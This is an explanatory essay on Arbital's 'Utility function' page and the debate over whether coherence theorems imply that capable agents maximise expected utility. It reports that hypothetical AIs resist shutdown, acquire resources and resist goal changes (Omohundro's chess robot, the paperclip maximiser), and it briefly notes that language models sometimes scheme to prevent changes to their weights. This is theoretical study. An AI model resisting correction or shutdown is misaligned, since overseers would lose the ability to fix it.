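# Arbital's "Utility function" page and its role in alignment theory

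## What the page says and where it came from

LessWrong's *Utility function* is a short page explaining a basic idea in decision theory, the formal study of how to choose. It began on Arbital, a wiki that closed in 2017, and is now on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the numbers match an agent's preferences. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a program. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, use utility functions to reason about machines that nobody has built yet. The page ends by justifying this use on the grounds that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be wasting something it wants.

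Most of the page defines the term and clears up misreadings, and nearly all of that is textbook material. Only the last few lines contain anything contentious.

### From Arbital to LessWrong

Arbital's founders wanted to build a successor to Wikipedia, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team's announcement of the move. The site's own description was a platform for "crowdsourced, intuitive explanations" of "everything", with that last word crossed out and replaced by "math". In *What's up with Arbital?*, one of the developers explained that this narrower plan failed because the team could not find enough people willing to spend the time on good mathematical explanations, and that a second plan, for online debate, had also failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to write about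 alignment, kept using the site. According to the import announcement, he wrote about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment-related subjects.

By early 2025, nobody could register or log in on Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. That February, the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong.

Yudkowsky is probably the author of "Utility function". Arbital's *By Tag*, an index to an archived copy of the site, lists the page with his name and a tagline that begins "The only coherent way of wanting things". Arbital was a collaborative wiki, so others may also have contributed. The date is less certain. The last line links to a tutorial, apparently *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for Arbital. If so, the closing paragraph probably dates from about 2017, and the rest could be older.

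The "Utility function" page is not among the nineteen Arbital pages that the import announcement recommends to new readers. It was a supporting definition for people who met the term on another page and needed to look it up. The same index lists pages where they might have met it. Its summary of a page on "instrumental pressures" says that almost any utility function for an AI implies subgoals such as rapid self-improvement and refusing to shut down. Its summary of another, on "Goodhart's Curse", describes an AI whose utility function is only a proxy for what people value.

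Two other pages have confusingly similar titles. LessWrong's *Utility*, also from Arbital and last edited in December 2015, sets a narrower usage for alignment research, in which "utility" always refers to a goal held by an artificial agent. It warns against attributing utilities over complicated outcomes to humans without further justification, because people are too inconsistent. LessWrong's tag page "Utility Functions" includes the absence of exploitable holes in an agent's preferences in its definition. Arbital's "Utility function" page leaves this condition out of the definition and treats the link between utility functions and exploitable behaviour as a claim that theorems are supposed to support.

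### The ice-cream example

The author starts with an agent that assigns utility 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. (Some of the figures carry a euro sign, which stands for units of utility and has nothing to do with money.) The agent then faces three lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each:

- A: a 50% chance of no ice cream and a 50% chance of chocolate.
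- B: vanilla for certain.
- C: a 30% chance of no ice cream and a 70% chance of chocolate.

The agent ranks the lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Arbital's *Utility function*, an older copy of the page, gives the sums in full. Lottery A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, lottery B has 5, and lottery C has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. So the agent prefers B to A, and C to B.

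A ranking of the flavours alone would not have been enough to get that result. If we know only that someone prefers chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to nothing, we can't tell whether they would give up a certain vanilla for a 50% chance of chocolate. That depends on how large the two gaps are, which the numbers record.

They record nothing else. The author points out that the agent would behave exactly as before if we doubled all three utilities, halved them, or added 5 to each. The first three rows below show this, and the fourth shows a change that does affect the agent's behavior.

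| Utilities of none, vanilla, chocolate | A | B | C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 8 (original) | 4 | 5 | 5.6 | C, B, A |
| 0, 10, 16 (doubled) | 8 | 10 | 11.2 | C, B, A |
| 5, 10, 13 (5 added) | 9 | 10 | 10.6 | C, B, A |
| 0, 25, 64 (squared) | 32 | 25 | 44.8 | C, A, B |

Replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is positive and b is any number, changes a lottery's expected utility from E to aE + b, because the lottery's probabilities add up to 1. This applies to every lottery, so their ranking stays the same. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation, and two utility functions related by one describe the same preferences. Squaring is not affine. It keeps the order of the flavours but widens the gap between vanilla and chocolate from 3 to 39, while the gap between nothing and vanilla becomes 25, so an agent with those utilities would rather flip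 the coin than take the vanilla.

The ratio between intervals stays the same under every permitted change. The interval from vanilla to chocolate is 3 units, which is 60% of the 5 units from nothing to vanilla. Doubling the utilities makes the intervals 6 and 10, and adding 5 instead leaves them at 3 and 5, so the ratio is still 60%. The ratio between the utilities themselves does change. Chocolate scores 1.6 times as much as vanilla in the first row and 1.3 times as much in the third, so calling chocolate "1.6 times as good" is meaningless unless we have agreed what counts as zero. Temperature works the same way. A rise of twenty degrees is twice a rise of ten on any scale, but twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten.

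The agent's choices also don't determine the exact utility of chocolate. The page mentions only in passing that it could be 8.1 without changing those choices. If we keep the utility of getting nothing at 0 and that of vanilla at 5, any value between about 7.14 and 10 fits the choices we have seen. If c is the utility of chocolate, the agent's preference for B over A means that 0.5c is less than 5, so c is below 10. Its preference for C over B means that 0.7c is more than 5, so c is above about 7.14.

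More choices would narrow the range. If offered a 62% chance of chocolate or a certain vanilla, an agent with c = 8 will choose the vanilla, since 0.62 × 8 is 4.96, while an agent with c = 8.1 will choose the gamble, since 0.62 × 8.1 is about 5.02. With enough such offers, an observer could estimate c as precisely as they liked. But any finite record of behaviour fits many utility functions, and even a complete record doesn't determine the zero and unit.

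### Misreadings

The author's first concern is that readers will think of utility as a substance. The agent wants chocolate ice cream, but not as a means of getting utility. Utility only measures how strongly the agent pursues chocolate compared with other things. Since we can double every utility without changing anything about the agent, there can be no fact about how much utility it collected over its life. We could drop the unit and state the value of everything relative to a scoop of chocolate.

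The misreading has a historical basis, because earlier economists did mean something like pleasure by "utility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modern notion starts from preference, and theorists then construct numbers to reflect it.

The agent also doesn't need to store the numbers. A program could consist of a table with two entries, one to pick B over A and one to pick C over B. The table contains no utility for chocolate, but on these choices the program behaves exactly like an agent that calculates expected utilities. In this usage, calling an agent an expected utility maximiser means only that its choices match those of someone picking the option with the highest expected utility, however it arrives at those choices.

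Utilitarianism has a similar name but is a different subject from expected utility theory. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes utilitarianism as a moral theory on which the right act is the one that brings about the greatest total utility for all people. Expected utility theory does not require an agent to care about other people, or to prefer chocolate to vanilla. An AI whose utility function counted only paperclips, the stock example in this literature, would satisfy it. Unlike expected utility theory, utilitarianism also requires adding one person's utility to another's. Each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the sum is undefined until someone specifies how to convert between the scales. According to a note on the companion LessWrong page, no accepted method for doing this exists.

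The longest warning concerns money. The theory does not require each extra dollar or scoop to be worth as much as the last. The author imagines someone for whom one unit of vanilla is worth 5, two are worth 7, three are worth 7.5 and four are worth 3, because of the stomach ache, so the second unit adds 2, the third adds 0.5 and the fourth subtracts 4.5. These values are consistent because utilities are assigned to complete final outcomes ("ate four units and felt ill"), not to individual scoops.

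Money usually behaves like the first three units, so a gamble can have a higher expected value in dollars than a certain payment but a lower expected utility. The page's example is a choice between $1,000,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000,010, with nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value is $1,000,005, which is $5 more than the certain payment, but most people would take the certain million. The author suggests utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1,000,000 and 1.2 for $2,000,010, which give the gamble an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 1 for the certain million.

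We have to convert each outcome to utility before averaging. Someone who averaged the dollars first and then looked up the utility of $1,000,005 would get a figure slightly above 1 and would recommend the gamble.

It follows that utility itself cannot have diminishing returns. Utility is the unit in which we measure how returns diminish, so an agent by definition wants a gain of 10 twice as much as a gain of 5. The author uses this to show how extravagant large utilities are, but the example contains a slip. The author supposes that gain X is worth 1,000,000 and gain Y is worth 1, then writes that anyone with those values would trade a certain X for a 1 in 999,999 chance of Y. That trade gives up something worth 1,000,000 for something worth about one millionth, which makes it a bad bargain by a factor of roughly a trillion.

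The author must have meant the reverse. A guaranteed Y is worth 1, and a 1 in 999,999 chance of X is worth 1,000,000 ÷ 999,999, or about 1.000001, so the agent should give up Y for the chance at X. The figure of 999,999 makes sense only on this reading, because at exactly one in a million the agent would be indifferent. The older Arbital copy has the same wording, so the import did not introduce the error. With X and Y swapped, the point still holds that few people who claim to value something a million times as much as an ordinary pleasure would give up the pleasure for a one-in-a-million chance at it.

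### The closing claim

Up to this point the author has explained what it means for an agent to have a utility function, but has given no reason to think that agents do or should have one. The reason comes at the end, under the heading "Motivations for utility", and depends on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is a course of action that is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Paying two dollars for a scoop when the next stall sells the same scoop for one is dominated if the buyer cares about money and sees no other difference between the stalls.

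Arbital's "Utility function" page says various coherence theorems show that if your behaviour fits no consistent utility function over outcomes, you must be using a dominated strategy. It also states the converse, that if you avoid dominated strategies, your behaviour can look like that of someone with a consistent utility function.

The second sentence is the contrapositive of the first, not its converse, so the two are logically equivalent. The first means that if an agent's behaviour fits no utility function, the agent uses a dominated strategy, and the second means that if an agent uses no dominated strategy, its behaviour fits some utility function. Both rule out only agents whose behaviour fits no utility function and who use no dominated strategy.

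The real converse would be "if D, then not F", or in plainer terms, an agent that maximises expected utility never picks a dominated option. It appears nowhere on the page, though it is much the easier half to defend. If one option is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none, it gets the higher utility, and a maximiser will take it. (The exception is a technical one. If the better option does better only in circumstances to which the agent gives zero probability, the two options tie, and the agent may take either.)

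The page claims that an agent that acts without waste has a utility function. Alignment researchers need this claim, rather than its converse, if they want to infer something about the structure of a future machine's preferences from its competence alone. The converse, that an agent with a utility function acts without waste, is a kind of guarantee to anyone who already has one. The author names no theorem and lists no conditions, leaving the argument to the linked tutorial, and critics have since disputed whether any theorem justifies the inference.

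## The argument that capable agents will act as if they had a utility function

The idea that capable agents will act as if they had a utility function predates the Arbital page. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was working on self-improving software, argued for it at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007, and Yudkowsky later developed it. Both wanted to predict how machines would behave without knowing how anyone would build them. They reasoned that waste hinders any agent, whatever its design or goals, so capable agents will tend to get rid of it, and an agent that has done so will choose as an expected utility maximiser would.

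### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Economists had been deriving expected utility from axioms since the 1940s. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, thought that this approach would not carry over to AI, because a system that has evolved in a complicated way need not obey the axioms. A stronger argument is that violating them leaves the system worse off, so he recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. He counted space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as resources. Every computation and physical action uses them, so a system with almost any goal has a reason not to waste them.

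Omohundro's simplest case is someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles. Other vulnerabilities involve uncertainty, either with known probabilities, as in roulette, or without them, as in a horse race. In a horse race, a bookmaker can find a set of bets that the victim accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. Omohundro's theorem is that a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks, with a utility function for its preferences and a probability distribution for its beliefs.

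Omohundro argued that a machine would come to have none of them because a system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for mistakes it has not yet made, whereas evolution corrects only the mistakes that actually occur. His example was a bird that attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours at a time, every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed the habit because the bird's ancestors never met shiny bumpers. He therefore expected economic theory to describe AIs better than it describes people. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he added that the system has an incentive to remove an irrationality only if doing so does not take too many resources.

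### A penny for the same slice

Yudkowsky's tutorial, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses pizza instead of car journeys. Suppose you prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. Failing to fit a utility function is not obviously a fault, so Yudkowsky wants to find a fault that you would recognise yourself.

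You are about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. The seller offers to swap it for pineapple for one penny. You prefer pineapple, so you pay.
2. Before you take the pineapple, the seller offers onion instead, free of charge. You accept.
3. The seller then offers mushroom instead of the onion, also free. You accept again.

You now have the slice you started with and one penny less. Refusing every offer would have left you with the same slice and the penny, so accepting them was a dominated strategy. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it worse off by its own preferences. If you don't care about pennies, the penny can stand for the time you spent swapping slices.

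The example doesn't settle which topping you should like best, since any consistent ranking would have protected you. It also gives only a ranking of outcomes, which the ice-cream example showed is not enough to rank lotteries. To get from a ranking to quantities, Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no single price per life fits the administrator's choices, the administrator could save more lives on the same budget by moving money from purchases that save few lives per dollar to purchases that save more.

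### Two pennies for the same switch

The tutorial's other main demonstration deals with risk. It adapts a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people choose between two gambles and then between two more:

- 1A: $1,000,000 for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5,000,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5,000,000, otherwise nothing.

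Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. Either choice is reasonable alone, depending on how quickly the returns to money diminish, but no utility function allows both.

Let n, m and f be the utilities of nothing, $1,000,000 and $5,000,000. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers 1A to 1B must have

m > 0.9f + 0.1n.

Preferring 2B to 2A requires

0.45f + 0.55n > 0.5m + 0.5n.

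Subtracting 0.5n from both sides of the second inequality gives 0.45f + 0.05n > 0.5m, and doubling that gives 0.9f + 0.1n > m. This is the first inequality reversed, so no values of n, m and f are consistent with both choices.

The choices conflict because each gamble in the second pair is a 50% chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first. For example, 1B offers a 90% chance of $5,000,000, so a 50% chance of playing it is a 45% chance of $5,000,000. The choices violate a condition that decision theorists call independence, which requires that a preference between two lotteries not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Here, each gamble in the first pair is mixed half and half with a lottery that always pays nothing.

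Yudkowsky gives an example in which these conflicting preferences lose you money. A switch is set to A. In one minute someone will toss a coin. On heads you get nothing, and on tails you play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, you face the second pair of gambles, and since you prefer 2B, you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin comes up tails. Now you face the first pair, and since you prefer 1A, you pay another penny to move the switch back.

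| Coin | Leave the switch alone | Pay at each offer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Nothing | Nothing, less one penny |
| Tails | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, less two pennies |

Leaving the switch alone is better however the coin lands. Critics have contested the demonstration's assumption that you decide on each offer without planning for the next one.

A natural defence of the usual choices is that certainty is worth something in itself. Yudkowsky agrees that certainty helps people make plans, but nobody can make many plans in the minute before the coin lands. He also grants that the feeling of certainty may have value, and that caring about it really does fall outside the expected utility formalism. His reply is that a minute of comfort is a poor reason to turn down a likely $5,000,000. He would have us ask whether the further $4,000,000 would improve our lives by at least a ninth as much as the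 first million did. If so, we should choose 1B and 2B, and if not, 1A and 2A. (The ninth comes from rearranging the first inequality, which holds exactly when m − n is more than nine times f − m.)

He treats probabilities the same way. Someone who gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance will value a promise of 0.8 apples on either result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will trade a whole apple for it. They then lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin falls.

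### The theorems

Arbital's "Utility function" page relies on this tutorial for its closing claim, but the tutorial contains no proof. In its sixth footnote, Yudkowsky describes the demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". The theorems are elsewhere, and two matter most to this argument.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the better known of these in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries, and it has four axioms:

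- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries, in the same proportion, with a third does not change the agent's preference between them.

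An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function assigns a higher expected utility to whichever lottery the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that this function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

The construction assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between the best and worst that the agent likes exactly as much. The outcome's utility is that gamble's probability of yielding the best outcome. The ice-cream agent is indifferent between a certain vanilla and a 62.5% chance of chocolate, so vanilla gets 0.625, which is the original 5 out of 8. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, reducing the lottery to a single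 gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The probability of getting the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility.

This theorem is not about waste, so the page's claim needs a further step. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says the usual argument is that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility violates one of the axioms, and that anyone who violates an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they could have been. The second half needs a separate demonstration for each axiom. The pizza example provides one for transitivity, and the switch example provides one for independence. Neither covers continuity or completeness, and much of the later criticism concerns completeness.

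Yudkowsky himself points to another result as "the real argument", the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, and admits that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The essay *Complete Class* comes close to one. Its numbers fit a street trader who doesn't know what the weather will be:

| Plan | Value if it rains | Value if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 2 | 2 |
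| Sell umbrellas | 10 | 1 |
| Sell ice cream | 1 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between the two stalls | 5.5 on average | 5.5 on average |

The coin toss beats staying at home in both kinds of weather, although neither stall does so alone, so staying at home is dominated. No expected utility maximiser would choose it either. If the probability of rain is p, selling umbrellas is worth 1 + 9p and selling ice cream is worth 10 − 9p, and for every p at least one of these is 5.5 or more.

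Wald's theorem generalises the connection. If no available policy does at least as well as the agent's in every possible state of the world and better in at least one, then the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to those states. The simplest version covers problems with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can randomise.

The essay favours this over a money pump because it doesn't depend on a hypothetical swindler. The trader has a better plan available in their actual situation. The theorem also concerns choices, not the preferences behind them. Kuzmics (2017) observes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that a follower of Wald may have preferences that disagree with expected utility and still always choose as if maximising it. For instance, a trader who looked only at the worst case would toss the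 coin, and so might a trader who maximised expected utility and thought rain exactly 50% likely.

But the table already contains numbers for how good each result is. Wald's theorem assumes these numbers and derives the probabilities, so it can't by itself show that an agent must have utilities. *Complete Class* derives the utilities by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state of the world, and then sketches a way to do so with weaker axioms.

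Yudkowsky's case rests more on the number of these results than on any one of them. Theorems with quite different starting points all lead to probabilities and utilities, and he thinks no rival account of rational choice has nearly as much support. This is a fair reason to take the framework seriously, but each theorem still depends on its assumptions, and if several theorems share an assumption, their agreement isn't evidence for it.

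### From coherence to AI

Even a perfect theorem would show only that incoherent agents are vulnerable to losses. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the situations in which an agent would lose may never arise. Someone with circular preferences about pizza loses nothing until they meet a seller who knows about those preferences. The argument therefore also needs a reason to expect that future machines will have got rid of their incoherence.

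Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives Yudkowsky's reason. In its version of the example, the traveller with circular preferences takes three $50 taxi rides and ends up back in the same city, $150 poorer. Strong pressure to perform well should remove behaviour like this, whatever the source of the pressure. The programmers may notice the bills, a training process may reward versions of the system that don't run them up, or the system may notice the loss itself. None of these requires knowing decision theory or caring about rationality, because it is enough to recognise a particular loss as a loss.

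The conclusion is more modest than Omohundro's. Yudkowsky does not expect any real agent to be perfectly coherent, because perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose we ask an AI how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 30%. We then ask how likely the statement and a certain lemma are to both be true, and it answers 40%, because the lemma suggests a proof. The answers are inconsistent, since two things can't be more likely together than one of them is alone, but neither answer was a foolish mistake.

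He does claim that humans will not be able to predict any large incoherence in advance. If we can work out that an AI will waste money in a certain way, a more capable AI can work it out too, and it will have reason to prevent the waste if the amount is big enough for us to care about. The AI will therefore look coherent to us, and we should reason about it as if it were. Similarly, an amateur shouldn't plan on a chess grandmaster making a particular blunder, because the grandmaster will make mistakes, but probably not one the amateur can name beforehand.

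Arbital's page also lists ways this could fail. Some incoherence might do the agent no harm and so survive. Training might produce great ability but leave one kind of incoherence in place, provided the agent also left it alone when modifying itself. There might be a better way to make decisions that nobody has thought of. And a powerful AI might not have gone through enough optimisation of the right kind. Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to expect that it would have gone through enough: the practical ways of building such an agent involve strong and general optimisation, and an agent that powerful would go on to optimise itself. They make an exception for a system that somebody makes powerful by running known algorithms on a great deal of hardware and then prevents from modifying itself or building other agents.

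These caveats affect how far we can rely on the conclusion. Arbital's page warns against making a plan for building AI safely depend on coherence unless the plan has other safeguards. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose title states its theorem, went further than Yudkowsky had. The theorem covers agents that are both reflectively stable and consequentialist, so we would still need to know whether a given AI is both.

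### What alignment theory builds on it

If capable agents act as if they had utility functions, we can describe any goal an AI has as a utility function. This is why the paperclip maximiser, an AI that values only paperclips, can serve as a serious example in the literature. Its goal is absurd, but an agent could pursue it without wasting anything.

Omohundro drew predictions from the form of the function alone. His example was a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. More matter and energy would let it play more chess, so it has a reason to acquire them. Over a long enough period, most of what it could acquire is in space, so "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. The programmer put neither aim into the robot, and almost any other goal would have led to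 the same two aims.

The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is considering whether to become a staple maximiser. It expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is, and ten paperclips and a million staples if it changes. It compares these futures using its current utility function, which gives staples no value, so it sees the change as a loss of 999,990 paperclips. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* adds that an agent must understand how its code affects the world for its goals to be stable in this way, and that a less advanced agent might change its goals by accident. This prediction is worrying for alignment because it implies that an AI with the wrong goal would resist correction.

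*Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides from Self-Aware Systems, lists several of these predictions as theorems, including that rational systems will resist shutdown. That is too strong. In his own talks, Omohundro called the tendencies "drives" and said that an agent will not follow them if its goals give it a reason not to. He also described three cases in which an agent would change its own utility function: when the function refers to its own stored copy, when storing it takes up too many resources, and when adding a taste for revenge would deter an enemy (a case he credited to Carl Shulman). In an example of the first case, a chess robot whose function refers to a counter in its memory instead of actual games can increase the counter. The predictions therefore depend on what the utility function is about as well as on whether the agent has one, and a critic can object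 that some utility function fits any behaviour.

These arguments can now be compared with the behaviour of language models, which sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), much as Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect. The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* raises two possible explanations. Almost any mind might converge on this behaviour once it is clever enough, or the models might be imitating what people have written about how AIs will behave.

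## Whether avoiding waste requires a utility function

According to Arbital's "Utility function" page, theorems show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be using a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) examined the theorems that alignment researchers cite for this claim and concluded that none proves it. Most are not about dominated strategies, and the one that comes closest assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

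Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about waste, and neither is the theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments, such as the tutorial's trade of apples on a coin toss, involve a sure loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes a number for how good each result is, and only an agent with complete preferences over results has such numbers. Thornley thinks Omohundro's derivation from vulnerabilities also fails on completeness, because Omohundro took preferences without cycles to be a full ranking.

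An expected utility maximiser always has complete preferences, because it compares options by their expected utilities, and given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So if an agent could have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, the page's claim would be false.

### The egg and the album

An agent that has to pick one of two options can still have incomplete preferences. Suppose you must choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, any small improvement to one would make you prefer it, just as someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars would prefer whichever pot gained a dollar. But adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't make you prefer it. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that persists after a small improvement to one of them.

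No utility function can represent preferences with a gap. If you rank neither the egg nor the egg with a dollar above or below the album, all three must have the same utility. But you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so it must have a higher utility.

Thornley uses a money pump suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang to test whether gaps lead to waste. In it, you start with the egg and a dollar (A).

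1. A dealer offers you the album (B) for both. You have no preference, so you might accept.
2. The dealer then offers you the egg without the dollar (A-minus) for the album. You have no preference here either, so you might accept again.

You now have the egg alone, when you could have kept the egg and the dollar.

In the pizza example, you preferred making each trade to refusing it. Here your preferences allow each trade but don't require it, so you can refuse the second swap without going against anything you want. Thornley's rule is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg and the dollar in step 1, and the egg alone is worse, so you keep the album.

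The rule never makes you act against a preference if your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming, and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose you turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. At least one of them is not worse than X, because otherwise you would have foreseen this and taken X. Say the rule forbids Y, because it is worse than X, and allows Z. This would go against your preferences only if you preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the rule would forbid it too.

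A commenter found a case where the rule needs an exception. You turn down $50 for a gamble with better prospects, the gamble pays only $10, and someone then offers to swap your $10 for $40. You should obviously accept, although $40 is worse than the $50 you turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

The rule also applies only to options you have already turned down. Suppose you start with the egg alone, and the dealer will swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If you refuse the first swap, you end up with the egg when you could have had the egg and a dollar. Thornley raises this case against a rule suggested by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which was to trade only for things you strictly prefer. But Thornley's own rule also permits the refusal, since you have not yet turned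 anything down. An agent can avoid both losses without deciding whether it likes the egg more than the album. To do so, it compares whole plans, discards any plan that another one beats, and keeps to one of the rest.

### Replies from Shah, Yudkowsky and Gustafsson

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that every theorem has assumptions, so a theorem doesn't cease to exist because it assumes completeness. He proved a small money-pump theorem of his own. It concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other and never loses money on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Otherwise it could make all three moves and end up where it started, with less money.

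Thornley answered that this proves only that the agent's preferences contain no cycles, which is much weaker than having a utility function. Shah himself had pointed out that the set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The two eventually agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone, but that the complete class theorem does if we also assume the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had reasonably left an assumption unstated. Arbital's page does not state the assumption.

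To supply the missing step, Yudkowsky wrote that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Under Thornley's rule, the agent does have a reason to object. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's case to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be as powerful as we like. That answers the logical question but gives no reason to expect anyone to build such an agent.

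The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended completeness in more detail. His book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. The argument for completeness uses a principle he calls decision-tree separability, on which the rationality of a choice depends only on what you can still reach from it. Once you have the album, you can no longer reach the egg with the dollar, so it can't be irrational to accept the egg alone. But the two swaps together are irrational, so the first swap must have been the mistake. Gustafsson infers that you must refuse the album whenever the next choice will be between it and the egg alone. He then uses this requirement to build a pump that your preferences force you to go through.

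Gustafsson objected to a proposal like Thornley's, arguing that someone holding the album has no reason at that point to rule out the egg. He added that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because someone with complete preferences would also avoid them.

These objections concern what rationality requires, whereas alignment researchers want to predict what capable machines will do. A machine might take past offers into account even if doing so is irrational. The page's claim is also about behaviour, so an agent that has gaps in its preferences and never ends up with a dominated result is a counterexample, whether or not it is rational. Gustafsson's last point still matters for prediction, because if pressure to avoid waste can produce either complete preferences or a habit of keeping to plans, we can't tell from that pressure alone which we will get.

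Thornley's defence is weaker when the agent doesn't know what trades are coming. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw the offers would take A at the start. Thornley later wrote that he had become less sure we should assume such foresight when predicting advanced AIs, and that they might therefore have transitive preferences after all. He did not make the same concession about completeness.

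### Whether agents would fill in their gaps

The preferences of an agent that follows Thornley's rule may still come to look more complete over time. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it won't trade the album for the egg alone, so it behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg. Each such choice settles another comparison. Thornley conceded that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

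Wentworth and David Lorell argued in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to fill in the gaps deliberately. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. This comparison has a mathematical basis, because a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy independence and a form of continuity. The agent then prefers option A to option B only if none of the functions assigns A a lower utility than B.

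Suppose a committee of two expects one of two offers, each with a probability of 50%. Under one offer, the first member would gain 10 units of utility and the second would lose 1. The other offer would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the offer under which it would lose utility, both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units. A committee that has made every agreement of this kind trades its members' interests against each other at fixed rates, as an agent with a single utility function does.

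The members can gain from such an agreement, but they need some idea of which offers are likely, and they must keep the agreement when the offer that arrives is bad for one of them. Wentworth and Lorell's agent therefore has to keep to a plan, just as Thornley's does. If only the first offer could ever arrive, no agreement would benefit both members, and the second member would keep vetoing the offer, so the gap would remain. We should therefore expect fewer gaps in an agent that faces many varied trades, but not necessarily none.

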